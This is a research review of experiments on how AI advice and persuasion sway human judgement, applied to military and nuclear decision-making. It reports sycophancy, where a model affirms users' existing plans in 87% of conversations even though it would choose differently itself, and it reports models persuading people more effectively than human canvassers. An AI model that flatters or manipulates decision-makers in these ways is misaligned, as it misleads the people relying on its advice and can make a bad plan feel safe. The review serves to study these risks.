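Someone may agree with an argument and still not act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had language models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, including one from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. People counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate page. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

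The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. An instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still added 16 points. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero, but with only 15 versions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship.

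Changes of opinion came mainly from people who did not already support the petition, but the additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. If that pattern extends to military advice, a model might influence a leader's actions more when the leader already leans towards an option than when the leader opposes it.

Two experiments with donations gave opposite results. In one, the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the model by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

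Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, reported a preregistered experiment, meaning that they had published their plan before collecting data. Of the 572 participants, about 423 made decisions and the rest served as human advisers. Each decider could win £97 in a lottery and chose in advance how much of it to donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a human adviser and some with nobody.

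People rated the model much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. It also wrote about eight times as many words and shared more facts. But people donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a human adviser and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

The smaller sample cannot explain the conflict. A rough calculation from the published averages and test results puts the effect of the model's advice, compared with no advice, between a £10 decrease and a £1 increase. An effect as large as the one in the fundraising experiment would have added about £21.

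A better explanation is that the two models had different instructions. The fundraising model had instructions to persuade people to give, using concrete facts about what a donation achieves. ChatGPT had instructions to advise on the decision and stay on topic, and it mostly went along with what people already intended. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it named an amount, it suggested £37 on average, almost the same as the humans did. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, so its advice in conversation followed the user's plan rather than its own choice.

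People liked the adviser and found it convincing, but it gave them little reason to change their minds, as we would expect if it were sycophantic. Such an adviser could still do harm by making a bad plan feel safer, though Maier and colleagues did not find that it made people significantly more confident in their decisions.

The experiments also used different charities and models. In the lottery experiment, much more money was at stake, and people who received advice had already named a provisional amount. The researchers told them whether their adviser was a model or a person, although only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they had one. Neither experiment compared an instruction to advise with an instruction to persuade while keeping everything else the same, so the difference in instructions is only the most likely explanation for the conflicting results.

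This distinction is a reason to look closely at what a military system's instructions and training reward. A staff tool that helps officers think through their own plan resembles the lottery adviser. A tool that must recommend and defend a single course of action is closer to the fundraiser, even if nobody designed it to persuade.

### What may carry over to military advice

The persuasive effect of making many claims that look checkable probably carries over to military advice. Briefings are full of such claims, such as missile ranges, unit positions and past behaviour, and a busy reader cannot verify each one. Six replies as long as those the models wrote in the debater experiments would total nearly 1,800 words. Most people would need about seven minutes to read them, which is all the time a president has to decide in Blair's timetable.

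The models' quick rebuttals may also give them an advantage in nuclear command, but only where people type to them. The American launch conference is a voice call, and nobody can speak 300 words in a second. If the models' advantage comes from speed, much of it might disappear on such a call, as it did when the researchers slowed the models down. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech. The advantage would matter more among staff who draft written assessments before a call or during a slower crisis. Those staff could also paste in prepared text, which the experiment prevented human persuaders from doing.

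The evidence is mixed on whether expertise would protect a military audience from persuasion. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who rated themselves as expert in physics, logic or probability resisted a model's arguments no better than others, though people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted better. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Eder and colleagues (2026) found that participants with more self-rated expertise changed their minds less, but they treat this result as exploratory. In the debater experiments, the models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Self-rated expertise is a poor proxy for a career in missile warning, so experiments with military participants are a better guide.

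In nearly all of this research, participants are not held accountable for changing their minds. Someone who changes an opinion about housing policy, for example, does not have to defend the change to a superior, a court or the public. An officer who expects to defend a decision might check a model's claims more carefully, or might rely on the model more because a well-argued recommendation is useful to cite if the decision turns out badly. These experiments do not show which is more likely.

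Most participants also heard from only one persuader, who was a stranger. A president hears from several people, some of whom he has known for years, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that a model's lead over strangers may not extend to trusted acquaintances. ChatGPT also became less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. A rival adviser might weaken a model's influence in the same way by pointing to its past errors. Later corrections have worked against conspiracy theories, which suggests that a second opinion can undo some of the damage. That protection depends on the second adviser having time to speak and not having consulted the same model.

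It is hardest to generalize from donations and petitions to irreversible acts. The largest stake in these experiments was a chance of winning £97, and the people who signed petitions gave up little more than their email address. Someone deciding whether to kill millions of people might demand far stronger reasons, and no experiment on small choices can measure how much stronger. Persuasion fades over months, but this is reassuring only in a slow crisis, where a leader has time to reconsider. Even then, repeated conversations might renew the effect, though researchers have not yet tested this. Under launch on warning, crews would carry out the order within minutes, while the effect on the leader was still near its peak.

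## How people weigh advice against their own judgement

Research on advice examines how one person combines an adviser's estimate with their own, whereas persuasion experiments measure how far a conversation moves a group of people. The standard experiment in advice research is the judge-advisor design, in which a person makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The person is free to ignore the advice, much like an officer using a decision-support system.

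### Weight of advice

Researchers calculate the weight of advice from these three estimates:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who ignores the advice has a weight of 0, and someone who adopts it completely has a weight of 1.

Consider an invented officer who puts the chance of an attack at 20%. A language model puts it at 67%, and the officer ends at 45%:

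(45 − 20) ÷ (67 − 20) = 25 ÷ 47 ≈ 0.53

Suppose the officer would act at 61%, a threshold from a simulated nuclear crisis described later. To reach it from 20%, the officer must move 41 of the 47 points towards the model's estimate, which takes a weight of about 0.87. The officer and the weights are invented, but they show how the result depends on the officer's starting estimate and the model's advice as well as the weight. An officer who started at 50% would need a weight of only 0.65 to reach 61% on the same advice. An adviser can also make up for limited trust by exaggerating. If the officer starts at 20% and gives the model a weight of 0.53, the model can still bring them to 61% by saying 97%.

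No single weight is correct. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use a standard rule for combining two estimates with independent errors:

Weight of advice = r ÷ (1 + r)

Here r is how precise the person thinks the advice is, divided by how precise they think their own estimate is. (Precision is the inverse of variance, so halving the variance doubles the precision.) By this rule, a weight of 0.53 means the officer considers the model slightly more precise than their own judgement, and a weight of 0.87 means they consider it almost seven times as precise. If both estimates rely on the same faulty sensor report, they share an error that averaging cannot remove, whatever the weight. The officer should then be less confident in the result than if the errors were independent.

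### Several advisers at once

Liu and Sinchaisri also studied how people combine advisers, using an online game that 69 people played for a university course assignment. The players acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. They saw numerical advice labelled as coming from the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The researchers had written all the numbers in advance.

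| Adviser, when alone | Weight pooled across all rounds | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| City's AI system | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI assistant | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The two methods put the human expert at opposite ends of the ranking. The pooled method counts a round more heavily when the advice is far from the first estimate. For example, if someone moves 2 points towards advice 10 points away, and 70 points towards advice 100 points away, their weights are 0.2 and 0.7. These average 0.45, but the pooled weight is 0.70. The margins of error were also wide, so neither ranking settles whether people trusted the machines more than the human. Anyone comparing weights from different studies needs to know how the researchers calculated them.

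When both AI systems gave advice, players put a weight of 0.35 on their own forecast, 0.37 on the city's system and 0.28 on the personal assistant. They had given their own forecast the same weight when the city's system was the only adviser. On these rough estimates, adding the personal assistant reduced the influence of the city's system but not that of the player's own judgement. Two independent advisers who disagree might therefore limit each other's influence. If both relied on the same model, its answer would get their combined weight of 0.65.

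An adviser who expects the listener to consult a machine too may also change the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri show mathematically that an adviser who can predict the machine's answer does best by shifting their advice in the opposite direction. In the simplest version, if the right answer is 40 and the machine will say 60, the adviser says 20, and a listener who splits the difference arrives at 40. The average error in the game was 24.9 with this tactic and 30.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The tactic backfires if the listener never consults the machine and hears only the 20. A staff officer who does not know whether the president has already asked a model would face this problem.

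Players often skipped advice that took effort to get. When they had to type a four-character code to see the personal assistant's forecast, they obtained it in 51% of rounds. With a ten-character code and an eight-second limit, they obtained it in 20%, and more than half of their attempts failed. Every player faced the codes in the same order, so fatigue may explain some of the decline. Still, advice that appears automatically on a commander's screen will probably have more influence than equally good advice that someone has to request.

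### The Wharton and Air Force findings

Papers from Wharton, Princeton and the Air Force Research Laboratory support narrower claims than Defense One drew from them in March 2026. Its article, *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, cited the research as evidence that language models could weaken military judgement.

The Wharton paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), reports three experiments in which participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

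In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to the chatbot got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% right when its answer was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting a machine's answer with little scrutiny.

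The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given its wrong answers anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. When the chatbot was wrong, access to it lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and people consulted it on about half of those puzzles. If it affected only those who consulted it, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy by about 27 points, which is still a large effect. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, rating their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

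In the second experiment, participants who had only 30 seconds per puzzle made more mistakes than those with no time limit, but they did not consult the chatbot more often. They followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those with no limit. This suggests that time pressure alone may not increase automation bias, which Shanahan expects to be worst in a crisis. However, the experiment was a mild test because participants had nothing at stake.

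In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among people who received neither money nor feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective, not more suspicious of the chatbot in general. Because the same participants received both money and feedback, it is unclear which helped. An officer in a real crisis would have a strong incentive to be right, but would get no feedback until it was too late to use it.

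These experiments measured whether people adopted wrong answers, not whether they recognised them as wrong. They therefore do not confirm Defense One's report that users rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong. Participants also rejected more wrong answers after feedback had exposed earlier errors.

Defense One attributed the Air Force finding to an Air Force Research Laboratory paper in the journal Cell. The paper is *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025). But Julia Grimmett, writing for the University of Southern California, describes it as an opinion paper by computer scientists and psychologists at the university, published in Trends in Cognitive Sciences, another journal from the same publisher. It argues that widely used models make people write and reason more alike. It synthesizes other research rather than reporting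 an experiment on advice.

The argument still matters for the judge-advisor design, which treats the first estimate as the person's own. If officers use the same model every day, their first estimates may already resemble its answers. They would then change their estimates little after seeing its advice, and the measured weight of advice could be low even if the model had influenced them strongly. Morteza Dehghani, who co-wrote the paper, told Defense One that model-written text also "washes away signals about who the author is". If every analyst's report came out in the same style, a commander who knows that one analyst tends to exaggerate could no longer recognise that analyst's reports by their style.

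In the Princeton paper *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people who tried to work out a number rule with an ordinary chatbot became more confident, but they found the rule far less often than people who saw random examples of it.

### Track record, confidence, length and order

People give more weight to an adviser they believe to be reliable, but some adjust for reliability less than others. In a national security experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the people who had done best in practice rounds changed their answers 20% of the time when an AI system was described as reliable and 16% when it was described as less reliable. Those who had done badly changed their answers about equally often in both cases.

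A good record can mislead people when the new question differs from the old ones. A model might have summarised a thousand routine reports correctly but never assessed a real nuclear attack, because none has happened since these systems came into use. Its record would then be weak evidence of how well it could assess one, which is the judgement that matters most.

An adviser's stated confidence can affect how confident people are in their own judgement. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed an AI system's stated confidence. The effect persisted after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback only partly reduced it. This could matter in a chain of command, because an officer might pass on a model's stated certainty as their own, and the next person would have no reason to suspect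 that it came from a model.

Advice may also make people less willing to say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. The effect could matter early in a missile warning, when "we don't know yet" may be the most accurate report.

Long explanations have a similar effect on confidence. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence. There is less direct evidence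 on fluency. Shaw and Nave expect fluent answers to encourage surrender, but their chatbot wrote fluently whether it was right or wrong, so their experiment could not isolate the effect of fluency.

Forming a judgement before seeing the advice also helps. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of slowing people down: making them decide first, making them wait for the advice, and showing it only on request. Overall, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing a recommendation and an explanation, but people disliked the methods that worked best.

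In Blair's timetable, a president has little chance to form a judgement before hearing advice, because the facts and the recommendation arrive in the same short briefing. A president without an earlier estimate has nothing to weigh the advice against, so the formula for the weight of advice does not apply, and the adviser's view may become the president's starting point.

### When explanations help people catch errors

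An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing, though it can also expose the mistake. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a language model's answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

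Explanations were more helpful in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023), in which people looked for the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. Checking whether a suggested route runs through a wall is much easier than solving a large maze. People accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations made checking easy in this way, and more when the explanation was hard to follow.

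The difference seems to depend mainly on whether an explanation makes the answer easier to check. A reader can trace a route through a maze but can test little in an argument about what a review really means. The Wharton puzzles show that people also need a reason to check. Anyone told that the ball costs 10 cents can add up the prices and get $1.20, yet many people still accepted answers of this kind. Money and feedback gave them a reason to check in the Wharton experiment, and larger payments also reduced overreliance in the maze studies.

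Some parts of a military assessment can be checked, like the maze. If a model says that a satellite has detected launches, an officer can look at the satellite data, and duty officers caught the false alarm of June 1980 this way. Claims about an adversary's intentions are much harder to check. When an explanation mixes both kinds of claim, an officer who verifies some of them may also come to trust the ones they cannot verify.

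People may also judge an explanation by whether it appeals to their values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement on a decision from agreement on the reasons for it. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One recommended the option that the person's values favoured and appealed to those values. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

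Participants were asked which adviser they would consult. In 40% of cases, they chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite option. They chose the adviser that agreed with both their values and their decision in 31% of cases, and the one that agreed only with their decision in 29%. People may therefore be more willing to consider a recommendation they disagree with if it appeals to values they share. For example, a model arguing for a strike might be more likely to persuade a cautious leader by claiming that it would save lives than by appealing to national prestige.

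That is only a possibility, because Park and colleagues measured which adviser people preferred, not how much any adviser changed their judgement. They also inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the supposedly opposite recommendation. The preference for shared reasons disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks. Participants also rejected all three advisers more often when choosing one to act for them (38% of choices) than when choosing one to consult (12%). People who would never let a machine act for them may still be willing to take its advice.

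### Advisers that sometimes decline to answer

A model could avoid giving some bad advice by abstaining, or declining to advise, when it is uncertain. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how abstention affects people's acceptance of the advice they do receive. They had 455 people make eight financial decisions each, choosing an option before and after hearing from an AI adviser. The adviser abstained on two of the middle four decisions for one group and always gave advice to the other. They then compared how often people switched to the adviser's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

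| Participants | Adviser always answered | Adviser sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves highly on financial skill | 38% accepted | 53% accepted |
| Everyone else | 73% accepted | 68% accepted |

The effect of abstention on self-rated experts was significantly more positive than on everyone else, whose small decline could have been due to chance. Abstention seems to have kept experts from losing patience. When experts had initially got a question wrong, those whose adviser always answered accepted its advice 57% of the time at first and 41% later. Acceptance did not fall among experts whose adviser sometimes declined to answer. People's belief in their own skill, rather than their actual accuracy, explained who responded this way.

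Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to mental effort, because experts found the adviser less tiring to deal with when it sometimes declined. But they estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point gap in the table, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

In the earlier research they review, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more likely to follow incorrect advice. If officers resemble the radiologists, those who would otherwise dismiss a model might take it more seriously when it sometimes declines.

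Whether this greater receptiveness is desirable depends on the quality of the advice, which was always sound in this experiment. The adviser declined at random, although participants had been told that it would speak when its input was likely to help. Experts could therefore learn nothing about its reliability from its silences, yet they became more receptive to it. A military model that declined to answer a few minor questions might make its users more receptive in the same way, then give them confident, mistaken advice on an important one. Testing this would require an experiment in which the adviser is sometimes wrong.

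## Experiments on machine advice in military decisions

Officers choosing targets may treat a machine's advice differently from people solving puzzles or deciding how much to give to charity. Researchers have therefore tested machine advice in simulated military decisions, such as whether an aircraft is hostile or whether to approve a strike. In some experiments people gave in to the machine's advice too easily, and in others they trusted the machine less than they trusted a human. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers did not all compare the machine with the same thing.

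### Identifying aircraft

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first practised on five pictures and learned after each whether they had been right. In the ten rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and some of the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden.

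After most answers, participants received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as either having "extensive testing and training" or still being in testing, and randomly chose whether the advice would be right. The adviser only identified friend or enemy, without giving reasons.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, but that figure understates the advisers' influence. There were two possible answers and the advice was right or wrong at random, so about half of it should have agreed with the participant's first answer. If participants switched only when the advice contradicted them, they changed their answers in nearly half of those cases. They had good reason to doubt themselves, since they had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing.

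People changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still in testing, however, they changed their answers more often for an algorithm than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may consider even an unfinished algorithm better than a half-trained analyst.

The chance of switching after AI advice also varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was an estimated 20% among those with the least, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias in people who know just enough about AI to overrate it. Because the advice was as likely to be right as wrong, a switch could either correct an error or create one. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rose from about 50% to nearly 70%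 as knowledge of AI increased.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The table gives Kahn and colleagues' main results.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
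|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice, overall | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched after advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Switched after advice from a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

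The cadets switched a little more than half as often as the public. (The paper's summary statistics give higher rates, 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy, but the cadets switched less in both sets of figures.) The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public treated the two almost alike. Whether the adviser was a machine or a human made little difference to either group.

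The last two rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. They show shares of all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. This is good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead than the public.

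The evidence on algorithm aversion is weaker. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. They write that they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their totals suggest otherwise. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so one would expect this many trials:

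702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 for the public

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 for the cadets

The paper reports totals of 1,592 and 516, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice. The advice should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those trials. If the totals also include the trials where the advice matched, someone who gave the right answer, received matching advice and kept that answer would count as averse to algorithms. Both groups would then score close to 45% simply because the advice was right about half the time and most people rarely switched.

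Why the cadets did better is also uncertain. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, but they cannot prove it, and their measure of experience and knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, who earned a tiny amount of course credit. They took part three years after the public had, and ChatGPT had come into wide use in between. They were also students, so their results may not hold for officers with decades of service.

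### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel had to decide whether to use force. The researchers built a close replica of a decision-support system that recommends targets in real operations. According to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assessed intelligence from either AI or human analysts about a target.

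Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at Haifa, summarises his study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

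The second experiment also gave participants some of the information behind each recommendation. This consisted of three pieces of source data, according to a reader's summary of the paper in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). With this information, the preference for human analysts shrank. According to the paper's abstract, the explanations reduced aversion, while Shereshevsky writes that more detail "eliminated the gap". Shereshevsky's claim is stronger, since a gap can become too small to detect without disappearing.

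According to the abstract, the explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, but a smaller gap does not by itself mean better decisions. Participants may have checked the data and found good grounds for a strike, or the data may have made the recommendation look better supported than it was. Testing recommendations that conflict with the data shown alongside them would help distinguish these possibilities, because only careful readers would reject such recommendations.

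According to the same reader's summary, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary also approved more strikes. Some officers may therefore be easier than others to persuade to attack, whoever recommends it.

### Reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza

The Israeli findings are hard to reconcile with press reports about how the Israeli military used such systems in Gaza. In the first week of April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a programme called Lavender (Sharma, 2024, *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*). Lavender reportedly gave every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, according to Responsible Statecraft. The reports, which relied on unnamed Israeli sources, described soldiers giving the resulting targets little scrutiny. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) quotes +972's claim that the role of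 human personnel in identifying militants "was pushed aside".

*Black Box Warfare* cites these reports. Another reader on Schneier on Security quoted a passage from the paper, which states that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war and that many operators reportedly approved its suggestions "in as little as 20 seconds". The reader wondered whether the personnel in the experiments had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

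Others dispute the reports. Kahn and colleagues write that the initial claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike was "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders were willing to accept. According to an account in the NZ Herald, an intelligence analyst vets target recommendations and a senior officer adds those that pass to a bank of targets. An article in JUSTICE describes it as a basic principle of the Israeli military that only a commander can make the final decision to use force, though that principle does not determine how long anyone spends on a decision.

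Outsiders cannot easily resolve this. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, urges caution about claims for these systems because details are scarce, Israeli intelligence is highly classified and the war has produced much misinformation. War on the Rocks (2026) calls the reporting on Lavender "politically contested".

Even if some approvals did take 20 seconds, that would not show that the operators had automation bias. A commander may have decided in advance that anyone above a certain score was a target and told operators to make only a brief check. The operators would then be following an order, and any excessive trust would be the commander's. An experiment on individual officers would miss this because it leaves out the commander's policy.

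Officers may also approve targets quickly because there are so many. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 in a day. One officer would need 25 hours to review a day's targets at half an hour each, but less than 17 minutes at 20 seconds each. Even sceptical officers could approve targets quickly if their superiors expected them to keep up. Staff cuts would add to the pressure. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American targeting team of 20 people using the Maven Smart System, which combines data to identify targets, performed about as well as a team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

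A machine's list of targets can also shape a decision by omitting other targets or the option of not striking at all, as War on the Rocks points out. The menu of war plans has a similar effect on a president's decision. *Black Box Warfare* used a replica system to test how people respond to a recommendation, but it did not test what they would have considered without one.

An older and better-documented case of misplaced trust in a military machine comes from 2003. Crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles relied on automated classifications over human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to the downing of two friendly aircraft, according to War on the Rocks. Horowitz and Kahn count three deaths and also blame the organisation, whose established practice was to use the automated settings, so the crews were partly following procedure when they trusted the machine.

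### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate senior officers, about AI in strategic deliberations, where leaders debate whether to use force. The survey used a conjoint experiment (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Officers read descriptions of imaginary AI systems whose features varied at random and said how much they would trust each one. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature raises or lowers trust.

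The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise and left humans some control. They also preferred systems that were under international oversight and that balanced harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Rank made little difference. Officers who thought Congress should approve the use of AI trusted it more.

Lushenko argues that these results contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The results show that officers place conditions on trusting AI in principle. But the officers read about systems and never received advice from one, so the survey could not test how they would respond to an actual recommendation. Lushenko also notes that trust can be partly performative, because leaders set norms about technology that their subordinates follow.

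The cadets' behaviour differed from their stated attitudes to AI. The public tended to agree that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, whereas slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. Yet the cadets were as willing to change their answers on an algorithm's advice as on a human analyst's, and once Kahn and colleagues accounted for other differences, attitudes to AI did not predict who followed its wrong advice.

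People can also accept a machine's conclusion while denying that it influenced them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, participants faced a military moral dilemma and received a suggestion from either a robot or a human. Many denied that the robot had moral judgement, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following its advice blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. Those may have been their real reasons, or the advice may have suggested them. We cannot tell which from people's written accounts of their own decisions. An officer who had adopted a model's argument might sincerely describe it as independent judgement.

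### Advice that was wrong at random

The clearest evidence of excessive trust comes from two experiments that simulated decisions to kill. Participants tried to tell enemy combatants from civilians in images that left them uncertain, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though it did so at random.

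The robot disagreed at random, so its objections contained no information about the target and any trust in them was misplaced. This makes the experiment an unusually clean test of overtrust. Someone who is right 70% of the time and reverses every decision the robot objects to will be right on only 30% of those decisions.

In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. In the second, participants trusted the most humanlike virtual robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. People reversed their judgements with every version, so the effect did not depend on a convincing human form.

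An Australian project found that AI had almost no influence on decisions to shoot. In 2024, researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra had participants choose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Some saw the scenes with labels from vision AI, which detects objects and marks them as, for example, a person or a vehicle. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports that the labels had no significant effect in simple situations where people felt confident in what they could see. It concludes that it may be premature either to fear that such labels will corrupt decisions or to hope that they will improve them.

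### Why the results point both ways

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments measured trust in machines differently. *Black Box Warfare* compared a machine with a human adviser, while Holbrook and colleagues compared people's judgements before and after a machine disagreed with them. Someone can prefer a human adviser and still change their judgement when a machine disagrees.

We cannot tell whether officers trust machines too much from a finding that they trust people more. For example, suppose officers approve 80% of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 60% of those a machine recommends. If half of the machine's recommendations are wrong, at least one in six of the strikes they approve on its advice is wrong, so they still rely on it too much even though they seem averse to it.

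People also seem to rely more on machine advice when their own evidence is poor. They reversed their judgements when the images left them uncertain and ignored the labels when they could see the scene clearly. In the aircraft experiment, they switched more often in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft and allowed less time. Because both changed together, the result does not isolate the effect of time pressure. Deferring to advice under uncertainty is sensible when the adviser is reliable, but it also left people most exposed to a bad adviser when they were least able to check its advice.

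High stakes do not reliably make people cautious. Israeli personnel were more wary of the system when a strike would harm more civilians, yet Holbrook's participants followed a machine's advice to reverse simulated decisions about killing. Neither experiment put lives at risk, but the Israeli participants belonged to a military that had been at war, so they may have found it easier to imagine the consequences.

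Participants may also have thought about blame. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blame a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act. An officer might therefore expect more blame for approving a strike that kills civilians than for letting a target go. A human analyst who vouched for the target would share the responsibility, but a machine cannot be punished. This would explain why participants were particularly reluctant to approve the machine's more destructive strikes. The explanation is only an inference, and fear of blame would instead encourage officers to approve strikes wherever superiors punish them for missed targets.

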